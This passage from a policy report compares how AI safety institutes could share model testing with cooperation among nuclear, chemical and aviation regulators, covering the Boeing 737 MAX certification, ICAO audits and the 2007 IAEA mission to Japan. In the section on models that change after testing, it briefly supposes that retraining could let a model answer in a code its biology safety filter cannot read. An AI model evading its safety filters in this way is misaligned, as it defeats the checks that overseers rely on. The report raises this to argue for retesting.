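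Dividing the work with no overlap would remove the second review that helped with the EPR and in the Network's 2024 pilot. It would be safer to have two institutes cover each of the most serious risks, such as biological weapons, and to divide up the rest.

Joint review should be easier for AI than for nuclear power in one respect, because a developer usually offers the same model in many countries. The EPRs in Finland and France had different control systems, so a fault in one might not exist in the other. A weakness that the Japanese institute finds in an AI model is likely to affect Canadian users too, and the developer can send one correction to everyone without rebuilding anything. The main exceptions are safeguards that vary between groups of customers, so a joint report would need to state which version the institutes had tested.

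Time is the main limit. Finland took more than five years to get from its first questions about the EPR's controls to approval of the overall design. The American evaluation of just one topic, the BWRX-300's steel modules, took 15 months. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. If several institutes spent two of those days deciding who would test what and three more agreeing on a text, they would have five days left for testing.

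They would therefore have to settle the division of work, the rules on confidentiality and the form of the report before any model arrived, much as the IAEA's toolkit gives regulators templates in advance. They could also exchange results immediately and publish the joint text later. The Americans and Canadians did this with the steel modules, publishing their joint report 16 months after the American evaluation and several months after the Canadian licence.

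Longer joint reviews would make sense for methods that a developer reuses across models. Nuclear vendors submit such methods separately from any licence application, and David Skeen of the American regulator told Wald that "once the reports are done, they're done". An AI developer could likewise submit its system for blocking dangerous biology questions, and several institutes could spend months trying to defeat it. They would then use their ten days with the next model to check whether the review's conditions still held. Such a review would expire much sooner than a review of a steel wall, because a more capable model may find or reveal ways around a filter that worked on the previous one.

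## Accepting another country's approval of an aircraft

The American and Canadian nuclear regulators share their work on a reactor, but each still issues its own licence. Aviation authorities rely on each other more heavily. When an airline buys a foreign aircraft type, the authority in the airline's country accepts most of the findings of the authority in the manufacturer's country and checks the rest. This can save years of testing, and AI institutes with ten days to examine a model have a clear reason to want a similar arrangement. But it also means that one authority's mistake can endanger passengers in many countries, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

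### Four things a country can accept

How much trust recognition takes depends on what a country accepts from abroad. The table runs from the weakest form to the strongest.

| What the country accepts | Example | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Measurements of how toxic a chemical is to fish | What the measurements mean and what to do about them |
| A finding | "This wing meets the strength requirement" | Whether the whole product is safe enough |
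| An approval | A certificate that allows an aircraft type to fly | Whether to make an exception |
| A foreign authority's general competence | A standing promise to accept whatever that authority approves | Whether to keep the promise |

Accepting one American aircraft certificate does not commit a country to accepting the next. Likewise, a Japanese institute can use British test data without agreeing that the model is safe.

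### Test data: the OECD's system for chemicals

The clearest example of accepting data alone comes from the chemicals industry. A manufacturer selling a new pesticide in twenty countries could face twenty demands for the same animal tests. In 1981 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted a decision on the Mutual Acceptance of Data. Under the decision, data from tests that follow the OECD's methods "shall be accepted in other Member countries for purposes of assessment", as quoted in slides from Concawe, a research association of European oil refiners.

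Common guidelines describe how to run each test. Laboratories must also follow the OECD's principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which govern how they plan, record and archive a study, and government inspectors check that they do. A further decision in 1989 set out how governments recognise one another's checks on laboratories, according to *Mutual Acceptance of Data*, part of an OECD progress report. A government has to accept data produced under these rules but draws its own conclusions, so two countries can reach opposite decisions about a chemical from the same study.

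So even the weakest form of recognition needs some trust in foreign officials, but that trust is narrow. A government relies on foreign inspectors to check whether a laboratory followed its plan and kept honest records. It does not have to share another ministry's view of how much risk is acceptable.

All 38 OECD members and seven other countries take part. The OECD credits the system with saving about €309 million a year and reducing animal testing. That figure is uncertain because *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management* (2019) gives the same total for all the OECD's work on chemicals. Concawe's slides cite an estimate of at least €150 million a year from avoiding duplicate tests. By either estimate, the system saves a lot while each country still makes its own decisions.

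### How countries recognise aircraft

An aircraft needs two kinds of certificate. The maker's home country issues a type certificate for the design after the maker has shown, through analysis, ground tests and test flights, that the design meets that country's safety rules. The country that registers the aircraft issues a certificate of airworthiness for that individual aircraft once satisfied that it matches the approved design and is fit to fly.

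Article 33 of the Chicago Convention requires countries to recognise another country's airworthiness certificate for an individual aircraft if the rules it was issued under meet ICAO's minimum standards. An American airline can therefore fly a Boeing to Paris without European engineers first reviewing the design.

The treaty does not oblige France to put the same type on its register. If a French airline buys the Boeing, EASA, which certifies designs for the whole EU, must first approve the type through validation. Its engineers start from the American certificate, review where European rules differ and anything unusual in the design, then issue a European certificate. The importing authority can also refuse or ask for more data, as Shepardson and Lampert (2026) explain in *Trump threatens Canada with aircraft tariffs, decertification over Gulfstream approvals*.

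A US–EU agreement in force since 2011 sorts designs and changes by how much foreign review they get:

- Acceptance: the other side does no review and issues no certificate of its own. This covers most repairs and minor changes.
- Streamlined validation: the other side issues its own certificate on the strength of the first authority's statement, without a technical review.
- Technical validation: the other side's engineers examine the design, concentrating on agreed subjects. New aircraft types go this way, as do changes that involve novel technology or an exemption from a rule.

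The sorting lets engineers spend their time on the features most likely to cause trouble. Its weakness is that it depends on someone noticing unusual features, and the maker and the home authority are best placed to do so.

### How the 737 MAX won approval

Boeing applied for certification of the first 737 MAX in June 2012, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved it in March 2017. The MAX was a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967, so Boeing applied to amend the existing type certificate instead of seeking a new one. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the size and position of the MAX's engines led Boeing to add software called MCAS, meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s. The software tilted the tail's horizontal surface to push the nose down when a sensor showed the nose too high relative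 to the oncoming air.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives the fullest account of how this design was approved. The FAA commissioned the review after the second crash. The team included specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, among them those of China, Indonesia, Canada and the EU.

US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to private companies, and the FAA had authorised a unit of Boeing employees to approve parts of the design on its behalf. Most aviation authorities delegate in some way, and the team did not object to the practice itself. But the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had delegated a high percentage of the approvals on the MAX and may have had too few specialists. The office knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. The team also heard of undue pressure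 on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, but during certification extended it to low speeds, where it became much more aggressive. Boeing did not update some of the documents it gave the FAA, and the description of the system was scattered across several of them. In early 2016 the description of MCAS was also removed from Boeing's draft manual for pilots. As a result, the FAA board that assessed pilot training did not fully know about the system.

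Two of Boeing's safety demonstrations looked better than they should have:

- A hazardous MCAS failure had to have a probability of no more than one in 10 million. Boeing multiplied the probability of the failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. The system itself therefore needed to achieve only one in 10,000. The team said this was not a standard approach.
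- Boeing showed that the aircraft stayed controllable after three seconds of unwanted tail movement at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees in total. MCAS moved the tail at 0.27 degrees per second, which makes about 0.8 degrees in the same time.

The FAA's rules for modified aircraft made the fault harder to see because they focused engineers on each change and the areas it affected. The sensor that fed MCAS was the same as on the previous 737, and no change affected it, so it fell outside that focus. But a false reading from the sensor could make MCAS, which was new software, push the nose down. The team recommended that authorities also examine the areas that affect a change.

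### What foreign authorities checked

The European and Canadian authorities had reviewed how Boeing managed the development of the MAX's systems, but both let the aircraft into service with an MCAS that relied on one sensor at a time. John Gradek, who teaches aviation management at McGill University, says in The Canadian Press' *Fact File* (2026) that the Canadian authority essentially rubber-stamped the aircraft.

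Even if the reviews were more serious than that, they may have had little chance of finding the fault. The joint team concluded that even the FAA's technical staff could not have learned from the certification documents which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the tail. A foreign engineer working from the same documents would have learned no more. Separate approvals gave passengers little extra protection here because they were based on much the same information.

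### The crashes and the groundings

Lion Air flight 610 crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. Investigators suspected that in each case a single faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down, according to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*. MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its repeated commands were the first two safety issues that the FAA (2021) addressed in its summary of the redesign.

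Nine days after the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to stop unwanted tail movement, but it let the aircraft keep flying. Other countries largely followed. According to the joint team, the problem with this is that authorities outside an accident investigation get little information, so they rely on the home state to act in their interest, and the home state applies its own view of how much risk to tolerate. Members of the team suggested that after a fatal crash, the FAA could tolerate only 10–25% of the risk it normally accepts while a fix is under way.

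After the second crash, foreign authorities stopped waiting for the FAA and grounded the aircraft themselves. China did so the next day, while the FAA was telling other authorities that the aircraft was still airworthy.

| Authority | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it to return |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| Indonesia | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| Singapore | 12 March 2019 | September 2021 |
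| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

Canada grounded the aircraft a few hours before the United States did, citing new satellite data on the flight's path. Authorities let it fly again in nearly the reverse order, with those that had waited longest for the FAA's lead also the quickest to accept the repair it had approved. Other factors affected the dates, including the pandemic and poor relations between Washington and Beijing, but the pattern suggests that trust in the FAA had become uneven.

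### Europe's separate return to service and the changes since

In April 2019 EASA told the FAA that it would approve Boeing's design changes itself and carry out its own broader review. Its pilots flew the modified aircraft in September 2020. EASA cleared the MAX on 27 January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA.

Europe required the same changes to the aircraft as the United States but set two operating rules that differed. Pilots could disconnect a false stall warning that might distract them, and they could not use the autopilot for certain high-precision approaches. Boeing also agreed to develop a third source of data on the angle of the nose. These differences were modest for a ten-week delay. Most of the benefit probably came from EASA being able to vouch for the aircraft from its own work, since European passengers had reason to doubt the FAA's word.

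In December 2020 the US Congress tightened the rules on delegation and required manufacturers to give the FAA details of any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a crew command. Abroad, the 737 Max case damaged general trust in American competence, the strongest form of recognition. AviationPros' *International Regulator Report Slams Boeing, FAA Over 737 Max Design and Approval* called the joint team's report a blow to the FAA's long-established primacy. European regulators delayed their endorsement of some later American decisions and pressed for further design changes, which caused friction with the FAA. Gradek said Canada now wants to go through American aircraft with a "fine-tooth comb".

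### Recognition under trade pressure

Canada's closer checks led to a dispute over business jets from Gulfstream, an American maker. The FAA had certified the G500 in 2018, the G600 in 2019, the G700 in 2024 and the G800 in 2025. By the start of 2026, Canada had approved none of them. Gradek said Canadian officials worried that the fuel systems could freeze. The FAA had temporarily exempted the G700 and G800 from some of its icing rules, according to FlightGlobal's *FAA exempts G700 and G800 from fuel-icing certification rules*. Gulfstream had until the end of 2026 to prove that the two models' fuel systems worked properly where ice might form, Newsday reported.

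On 29 January 2026 President Trump wrote that the United States was "decertifying" all aircraft made in Canada, including the Global Express jets of Gulfstream's competitor Bombardier, until Canada approved the Gulfstreams. He also threatened a 50% tariff. American owners had 5,425 Canadian-made aircraft in service, and American Airlines and Delta used some of them on regional routes. The White House told Global News that the threat covered only new aircraft. Shepardson and Lampert reported that the FAA did not appear able to revoke a certificate for economic reasons. Airline officials feared that doing so would give other countries a powerful weapon.

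Canada approved the G500 and G600 on 15 February (Morrison, 2026), 17 days after the threat and more than seven years after the United States certified the G500. It approved the other two models on 23 February (Bloomberg, *Canada Greenlights All Gulfstream Jets After Trump Threats*, 2026).

Canada's transport minister, Steven MacKinnon, denied that the threat had influenced the approvals. Some evidence supports him. Europe had certified the G800 in April 2025. The Canadian certificate for the G500 and G600 also lists additional requirements in nine areas, including the fuel system and operation after long exposure to cold, as Niles reported in *Canada Certifies G500, G600 With ‘Additional Requirements’*. But Gradek said Canada's position changed after the threat, and Canada approved the G700 and G800 months before Gulfstream's deadline for the icing proof. The threat very probably sped up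 the decision. This weakens Canada's approval as an independent check, though it does not show that the aircraft are unsafe.

On the American side, recognition continued despite a threat from Trump. In September he threatened to ban sales of Bombardier aircraft unless the company built them in the United States, according to ABC News' *Trump threatens Canadian jetmaker Bombardier, which has an extensive US footprint* (2026). He dropped the threat in October after a Kansas senator pointed to the company's workers there. The administration had taken no action against Bombardier, and it was unclear how the government could have kept out FAA-approved jets, according to Reuters' *Trump drops threats against Canadian jet maker Bombardier, citing U.S. jobs* (2026).

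The larger country kept its approvals in place because its safety law and its own voters made them hard to withdraw, while the smaller country changed its timetable. AI institutes should expect similar pressure if their results begin to decide who can sell a model. An institute without a legal duty to examine models would find it harder to resist than Canada's aviation authority did. Data and findings attract less of this pressure than approvals because they do not by themselves close a market.

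### What AI institutes could accept now

For an AI model, test data means the full record of a test, including the prompts, the model's answers, the settings and the marks. Institutes could start accepting these records from each other now, because a second institute can read the transcripts and mark them again itself. This matters because reviewers differ for good reasons. Canadian staff, for example, pointed out that copying *The Waste Land* is legal in Canada, so Canada could accept Singapore's transcript but reject its mark.

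The Network has only part of what makes the OECD's system work. Under its best practice document, evaluators should keep suitable logs, but they have so much freedom over prompts and settings that the document is less strict than a chemical test guideline. Nobody inspects the institutes. Members could begin by fixing the whole procedure for a few tests and promising to use a partner's data from those tests without repeating them in full.

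Findings are harder for a partner institute to accept. "The model gives a novice no significant help in making a biological weapon" is a judgement that depends on which tasks the testers chose, how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities and what they count as significant. A partner would want to see the underlying data. But institutes have most reason to withhold data on biological and cyber attacks, so a partner may have to accept findings without the data on the risks where a mistake would do the most harm.

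Institutes that already work closely together could avoid this problem by letting a few of each other's security-cleared staff read the logs at the institute that ran the test. Britain and the United States are the obvious pair, since they ran joint tests in 2024. Doubts about the American institute's independence make such access more important. A White House that wanted a favourable result could quite easily influence the wording of a finding, but it would struggle to alter thousands of transcripts without a visiting tester noticing. It could still choose which tests to release, so the visitors would need a list of every test the institute had run.

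Countries cannot yet recognise each other's approvals of AI models, because almost no such approvals exist. Even the EU's AI Act does not require developers of general-purpose models to obtain the AI Office's approval before selling them. But others may treat a test as an approval. A ministry that buys software, for example, may read "tested by the British institute" as "safe to use", even if the institute called its findings preliminary. Institutes could reduce this risk by stating in their reports which questions they did not examine.

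General trust in a foreign institute's competence would take even longer to develop. The FAA earned its reputation over decades of safe flights and lost part of it over a single aircraft, the Boeing 737 MAX. AI institutes have existed for only about three years and have no comparable record.

For now, all institutes in the Network should therefore accept each other's data from a few fixed tests. Close partners that can inspect the evidence should also accept each other's findings. Every institute should keep the right to repeat a test.

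### The risk of spreading one authority's mistake

Critics of recognition can point to the Boeing 737 MAX. If every country accepts one authority's work, every country also inherits its mistakes. Suppose five authorities each have a 20% chance of missing a certain fault. The chance that all five miss it is about 0.03% (0.2⁵) if they work independently, but 20% if four of them accept the first one's answer.

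The calculation assumes that the five reviews are independent, but those of the MAX were not. Suppose that the maker's documents omit the fault in one case in ten, so nobody relying on them can find it. The chance that all five authorities miss the fault is then just over 10%, and adding reviewers barely lowers that chance. To do better, at least one authority has to use different evidence, for instance by flying the aircraft with a failed sensor.

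Recognition can help free up time for that. An institute that accepts a partner's scores on a standard hacking test has more of its ten days left for a test nobody else has tried. If five institutes each run the same test, they will all miss whatever it does not measure. If one runs it, another repeats a sample and the other three try something new, the Network measures more with the same staff.

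The objection still has force, especially when institutes accept a partner's approvals rather than its data, because they can find an error in a transcript but not in a certificate alone. If accepting foreign work becomes a habit, a government may also see little reason to pay for testers who mostly read other people's results, and an institute that loses those testers can no longer tell when a partner is wrong. Members could repeat a small sample of each other's work in joint tests, which would guard against both problems at modest cost.

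### Models that change after testing

A type certificate describes one design. Boeing cannot legally change that design without approval from the FAA or from employees acting on the FAA's behalf. Foreign authorities learn of major changes through the validation system. An airline that buys a 737 can therefore be confident that its aircraft matches the type the authorities examined.

An AI developer can retrain a model, rewrite its standing instructions, loosen a filter or connect it to new tools at any time, usually without telling an institute. New versions also arrive quickly. Anthropic released Mythos 5 and two successors within five months, while certification of the MAX took more than four and a half years. By the time a second country has read a report on an AI model, few people may still use the version it describes.

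Easy updates also help safety, because an AI developer can correct a faulty safeguard for every user within a day. The MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months while Boeing repaired it and the FAA checked the work. Requiring foreign approval of each AI update would delay fixes to safeguards, so AI needs a lighter system than aviation's.

Institutes could adapt the way the US–EU agreement sorts changes:

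| Change to the model | Response by institutes |
|---|---|
| New price or a redesigned app | Earlier results stand |
| New safeguards, standing instructions or tools | The developer gives notice, and one institute repeats a short set of tests for all |
| New training that adds abilities | Earlier results lapse, and the institutes test again |

The MAX shows where such a scheme could fail. Engineers concentrated on what had changed, while the danger came from new software acting on an old sensor. Similarly, an AI model's filter for dangerous biology questions could stop working without being changed, if new training teaches the model to answer in a code that the filter cannot read. Institutes should therefore classify changes by how they could affect the whole system, and repeat some tests of the unchanged parts. Small changes can also add up, so earlier results should lapse after a fixed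 period even if no single change seems important.

The scheme depends on developers disclosing changes to their models. An institute could check for changes by asking the model the same questions every week, but this catches only large shifts. If a model's success rate is near 50%, a drop of ten percentage points between two runs is barely distinguishable from chance, even with about 200 questions in each run. It would be more useful for developers to promise in the access agreement to give notice of changes. Published results should also include the test dates and model version, so that an institute abroad can see whether they still apply to the model its citizens are using.

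## Reviewing each other's institutes and regulators

An institute that accepts a partner's test data has to trust testers it has probably never seen at work. In the OECD's system for chemicals, government inspectors visit the laboratories to give that trust a basis. Nuclear and aviation bodies also review the regulators. Their procedures range from meetings where governments question each other's reports to audits that produce a public score.

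### Four procedures, from mildest to strictest

| Procedure | Who reviews whom | How often | What becomes public | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Governments question each other's reports | Every three years | A summary, and each national report unless its author objects | The country reports its progress at the next meeting |
| IAEA missions | Foreign experts review a regulator or a plant | When a government asks | Usually the report, if the government agrees | A follow-up mission, if the government asks |
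| WANO reviews | Staff of other operators review a plant | About every four years | Almost nothing | A follow-up visit about two years later |
| ICAO audits | ICAO's auditors examine a state's aviation authorities | No fixed interval | Scores by subject, and serious concerns | The state draws up a plan of repairs, which ICAO checks |

The Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026) describes the latest round of national reports and questions. The reports were due in September 2025, questions in December and answers in March 2026. Governments asked 5,481 questions and left only 79 unanswered. In April they met in Vienna for two weeks and split into seven groups, each with a mix of countries that had large, small or no nuclear programmes.

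Each group reached its verdicts by consensus, so the country under review had a say in the verdict on itself. The groups praised 229 practices and made 57 suggestions, fewer than one for each of the 79 parties that gave a presentation. They also listed 164 "challenges", meaning difficult tasks or weaknesses a country must deal with. Parties noticed that some groups judged differently from others, despite new checklists meant to prevent this.

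Thirteen of the 98 parties, none of which has a nuclear power plant, sent no report. But 33 parties asked no written questions, including Mexico, which runs two reactors. The public often learns a country's result from the country itself. For example, the Lithuanian regulator, VATESI, announced in *Lithuania’s success in implementing the provisions of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that everyone at the meeting had agreed Lithuania was properly fulfilling its obligations.

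IAEA missions involve much closer contact. In an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission, senior regulators from abroad compare a country's nuclear laws and its regulator's work with the IAEA's safety standards. The host first answers a long self-assessment questionnaire. The visitors then read documents, interview staff, watch an inspection and write recommendations and milder suggestions. An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) reviews a nuclear plant in a similar way, spending about three weeks watching how staff run and maintain the reactors. Both kinds of mission need an invitation, although EU law obliges member states to invite a review of their regulator at least every ten years.

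WANO's reviews are stricter because they are a condition of membership. Each visit lasts two or three weeks, and the report also goes to the head of the company. After Fukushima, WANO made the reviews more frequent and extended them to cover preparations for severe accidents. Outsiders cannot learn from WANO whether a particular plant did badly or whether its owner fixed the faults.

### ICAO's audits and scores

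ICAO audits governments rather than airlines. Since its Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme began in 1999, it has collected results from 187 of its 193 member states. Auditors put standard questions to the authorities in eight areas, which range from aviation law and the licensing of pilots to aerodromes and the investigation of accidents. They ask for evidence and mark each answer satisfactory or unsatisfactory. As the South African law firm Deneys explains, the score is a simple percentage:

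score = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

Nigeria's results for aerodromes show how the score works. In 2023, auditors marked 53 answers unsatisfactory, according to African Pilot (2026). The published figures imply that 124 questions applied, so 71 answers were satisfactory and the score was 71 ÷ 124, or 57.3% (African Pilot gives 57.5%). In April 2026, a follow-up mission raised the score to a preliminary 95.16%, which corresponds to 118 satisfactory answers. Nigeria's score across all eight areas rose from 70.23% to 91.45%.

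Every question counts equally, so an authority that lacks a written procedure loses as many points as one that lacks inspectors. This makes the score easy to calculate but a poor measure of how serious the faults are.

The world average reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO, or 69.8% according to Aviación al Día. States were weakest at resolving known safety problems, keeping enough qualified staff and carrying out continuous inspections. Accident investigation was also weak, averaging 56.05% in ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024*.

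ICAO reports urgent dangers through a separate finding, the "significant safety concern", so a low score does not necessarily mean that it sees one. Auditors make this finding when a state lets an airline or other approved organisation keep operating below the minimum standards, creating an immediate risk to international flights. ICAO informs other governments, and it publishes the concern if the state does not resolve it quickly. The finding is about the state's supervision and does not mean that every airline there is unsafe. Anyone can look up a state's scores in ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*.

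Some of those scores are old. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) counts 20 audits and other activities in 2025, with seven more postponed. At that pace, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach each member once. It worked faster in the previous three years, completing almost 100 activities. A state that has lost half its inspectors since its last audit could still display a good score. Serkan Simitcioglu, who helps run the programme, sees a need to explore time limits for old results, but ICAO has not decided to introduce them.

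### Do better scores mean fewer accidents?

If the audits measure something useful, states with high scores should have fewer accidents. Worldwide totals cannot show whether they do. In 2025 the average score rose and fatal accidents on scheduled commercial flights fell from ten to four, but deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one accident killed 260 people. Changes of this size could easily be random.

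Comparing countries is a better design, but fatal accidents are so rare that most countries have none in a typical year. Suppose a country has 200,000 departures a year and the world's 2025 rate of 0.11 fatal accidents per million departures. It would average one fatal accident about every 45 years, compared with about every 23 years for a country of the same size with twice the risk. Over ten years, the safer country has an 80% chance of no fatal accident and the other has a 64% chance, so their records would often look the same.

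A researcher could pool many countries and years, or count all accidents (85 in 2025) instead of only fatal ones. But rich countries can usually afford newer aircraft, better airports and better weather forecasts as well as a well-staffed authority, so they could have high audit scores and few accidents even if the audits did nothing.

Following the same states before and after an audit would partly solve this problem. But ICAO gives priority to states where it sees more risk, and a state that has just had an unusually bad few years would probably improve even without an audit. The researcher would need to compare audited states with similar ones that ICAO had not yet audited, and ICAO has now audited all but a few.

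An authority with a good audit score can still make serious mistakes. The FAA had detailed rules, inspectors and certification procedures when it approved the 737 MAX without understanding MCAS. An audit can show that an authority has the means to do its job, but auditors rarely recheck its engineering judgements.

### The 2007 mission to Japan

The most instructive case of peer review is an IRRS mission to Japan in June 2007, less than four years before the Fukushima accident. Ten experts from nine countries, led by the head of the French nuclear regulator, spent six days reviewing Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA). A smaller team had come in February to check the agency's self-assessment.

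Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, was attached to the energy agency of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Both the agency and the ministry promoted nuclear power. The IAEA's standards required a regulator to be "effectively independent" of bodies that did so. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) described the arrangement, quoted the requirement and concluded that NISA met it. It suggested only that the law could reflect NISA's independence more clearly in future. Its formal recommendation on government roles instead concerned the overlap between NISA and a commission that rechecked NISA's licensing work. Independence was not among the five matters to which the review team gave high priority.

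After the accident, a different account of the 2007 review became common. The Japan Times' *Time to give nuke watchdog teeth* (2011) reported that the IAEA had advised Japan in 2007 to preserve its regulator's independence. The IAEA team that visited in 2011 wrote similarly in its *Final Fukushima Mission Report* that the 2007 mission had highlighted both the unclear roles and NISA's independence. That is accurate about the roles but overstates what the mission said about independence, since its conclusion would have given a minister no reason to move NISA out of the ministry.

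The 2007 team did better on technical matters. It noted that Japan had no regulatory requirements for accidents beyond those that plants were designed to withstand, and suggested that NISA continue its work on such accidents. It also wanted operators to send NISA a summary of the safety review that each plant carried out every ten years. According to the IAEA report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the suggestion about severe accidents appears to have prompted no further effort, and operators still did not have to submit their ten-year reviews.

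Those gaps mattered at Fukushima Daiichi. Its original permit was based on a maximum tsunami height of 3.1 metres. In 2002 the plant's owner, TEPCO, raised the estimate to 5.7 metres, but NISA did not review the new figure. The tsunami of March 2011 reached 14 to 15 metres. The IAEA later concluded that stricter periodic reviews would have given TEPCO and NISA a formal occasion to reconsider such dangers.

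Japan left NISA inside the ministry and had not invited a follow-up mission by the time of the accident. It made inspections somewhat more flexible in 2009, but as of 2011 the law still fixed their type and frequency. Masakazu Shima, a Japanese regulator, slightly overstated the case when he said in the Associated Press report *IAEA* (2016) that Japan never acted on the mission's criticism of inspections.

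A commission appointed by Japan's parliament judged the regulators much more harshly. NAIIC's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO, and called the regulators' independence "a mockery". In one case, NISA told operators that they need not consider a total loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. NISA did not respond to several requests for evidence of this, so the commission obtained it using parliament's legal powers.

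The commission had six months and heard from 1,167 people, while the reviewers had six days, no legal powers and a file of documents chosen by their host, so they had little chance of discovering collusion. But they could have seen the conflict of interest in METI's two roles without any secret documents. The most likely explanation for their mild verdict is tact, because they were guests of a fellow regulator on a mission that the IAEA called "neither an inspection nor an audit". They may also have believed that NISA was independent in practice. Either way, their assurance was worse than saying nothing because it gave Japan's government a foreign endorsement to cite.

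The next mission had more effect. Its procedure was much the same as in 2007, but this time the host wanted to change. Japan had created a separate regulator in 2012, and an IAEA team concluded in January 2016 that the regulator had shown independence and transparency, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA praises reform of Japan's nuclear regulator* (2016). The team also criticised the regulator's inspections and technical skills, and its chairman publicly accepted the criticism. Parliament changed the inspection law in 2017, and foreign experts returned in January 2020 to check progress.

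### The European stress tests

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, EU leaders called that month for a safety check of every nuclear plant in the Union, a review that no country with plants could easily avoid. Regulators agreed on common questions about whether a plant could survive an earthquake or flood worse than its designers had assumed, how long it could go without electricity or cooling water, and what staff would do if the fuel began to melt.

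In the EU's nuclear stress tests, plant operators answered the questions first and national regulators checked their answers. In early 2012, experts from other countries and the European Commission questioned the regulators and visited some of the plants. Fifteen EU countries took part, along with Switzerland and Ukraine. In October 2012, the Commission reported that nearly every plant needed improvements and estimated the total cost at €10–25 billion. Regulators published their reports and then national plans for the improvements. Their foreign counterparts reviewed those plans in 2013 and 2015.

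Reviewers had less room for tact in the stress tests than on the mission to Japan. They put the same questions to every country at the same time, so weak answers were easy to spot by comparison. Publication let the press and neighbouring governments see what each regulator had promised, and the later reviews gave each regulator a date by which to show progress.

Still, it is unclear how much of the result came from the procedure. Three reactors had just melted down, which gave ministers an unusual reason to pay for repairs. The review also relied on operators' own assessments, allowed foreign experts only short visits, and concentrated on the dangers that Fukushima had exposed, so it could have missed other kinds of faults.

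### Candour and pressure

WANO keeps its reports confidential because staff admit mistakes more readily if the admission will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. The Japanese case supports this reasoning, since the parliamentary commission found that TEPCO opposed new safety rules partly because they might weaken its position in court. Confidential contact with ordinary staff can also reveal what managers hide. TEPCO's falsified safety records came to light in 2002 because employees reported them.

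But secrecy reduces the pressure on a government or company that would rather do nothing. If a parliament has never seen a recommendation, it cannot ask why the regulator ignored it. Public scores also give officials something to gain by improving. Nigeria's airport authority celebrated its higher score, and South Africa could point to a preliminary score of 95.12% and eighth place in the world.

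A public score can also lead states to focus on whatever raises it. A state that needs more satisfactory answers may write missing procedures before it hires inspectors. ICAO has tried to limit this in its new questions on safety management, which took effect in August 2026. It trained more than 110 auditors to tell whether staff use a procedure or it exists only on paper.

One compromise is to publish the findings and deadlines but keep interviews and raw evidence confidential. IRRS missions already do roughly this when the host agrees. Reviewers who expect publication may soften their findings, but precise questions make this harder. For example, "Can a minister who promotes nuclear power overrule the regulator?" leaves less room for a diplomatic answer than "Is the regulator effectively independent?", and the team in Japan could have answered it from an organisation chart.

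### Shared inspectors for small states

Some aviation authorities get low scores because their countries are too small to employ a specialist in every subject. A state with a handful of airliners still needs people who understand engines, pilot training and air traffic control. Neighbouring states can solve this by sharing inspectors through a regional body. In the Eastern Caribbean, one authority serves several island states. In East Africa and the Pacific, regional bodies lend expertise to national authorities, which usually still issue the certificates. Each state remains responsible under the Chicago Convention, even when a regional body does the inspection.

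Regional bodies also have to be checked. ICAO now assesses and scores them so that states know how far they can rely on them. The assessments are voluntary, and the regional body pays for them. The East African body was the first to complete one under the revised scheme, in October 2024, covering general criteria and airworthiness. ICAO expects to assess a group of African authorities by the end of 2026, and the Pacific body may follow in 2027.

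Besides paying the fee, a state that always borrows inspectors risks never training its own, and a mistake by the shared team can affect every member. But without sharing, small states would often have no specialist at all, so the arrangement is usually worthwhile. The Network could likewise maintain a small group of testers and a reserve of computing time for members such as Kenya, whose institute has designed tests but has no record of running a model in a joint test. If a review found a shortage, the Network could then offer help as well as criticism.

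### A review for AI institutes

The AI institutes do not appear to have a procedure for reviewing each other. The Network's public documents cover testing methods and joint tests, but do not describe examining a member's independence, staff or records. The joint tests let members compare scores, and in the 2024 pilot members found a fault in Singapore's scores. The tests cannot show whether a minister has changed a report or whether an institute could repeat its own work.

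A review would need fixed questions and evidence that visitors can check. These six items would cover most of what a partner needs to know before it relies on an institute's results:

| Item | What reviewers examine | What the institute should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from developers | Funding, access agreements, staff's financial interests and recent employers | No developer can change or veto a finding, and nobody tests a recent employer's model |
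| Independence from ministers | Laws, appointments and changes to draft reports | Ministers cannot alter a technical finding, and the institute records every decision to withhold one |
| Staff | Skills, vacancies and turnover | At least two people can run each type of test that the institute publishes |
| Computing resources | Budgets, contracts and waiting times | The institute can rerun its largest recent test within ten working days |
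| Model access | Agreements, dates, model versions and safeguards | Each report states exactly what access the testers had and for how long |
| Reproducibility | Code, settings, transcripts and marks for results chosen by the reviewers | Visitors get the published score again, within its stated uncertainty |

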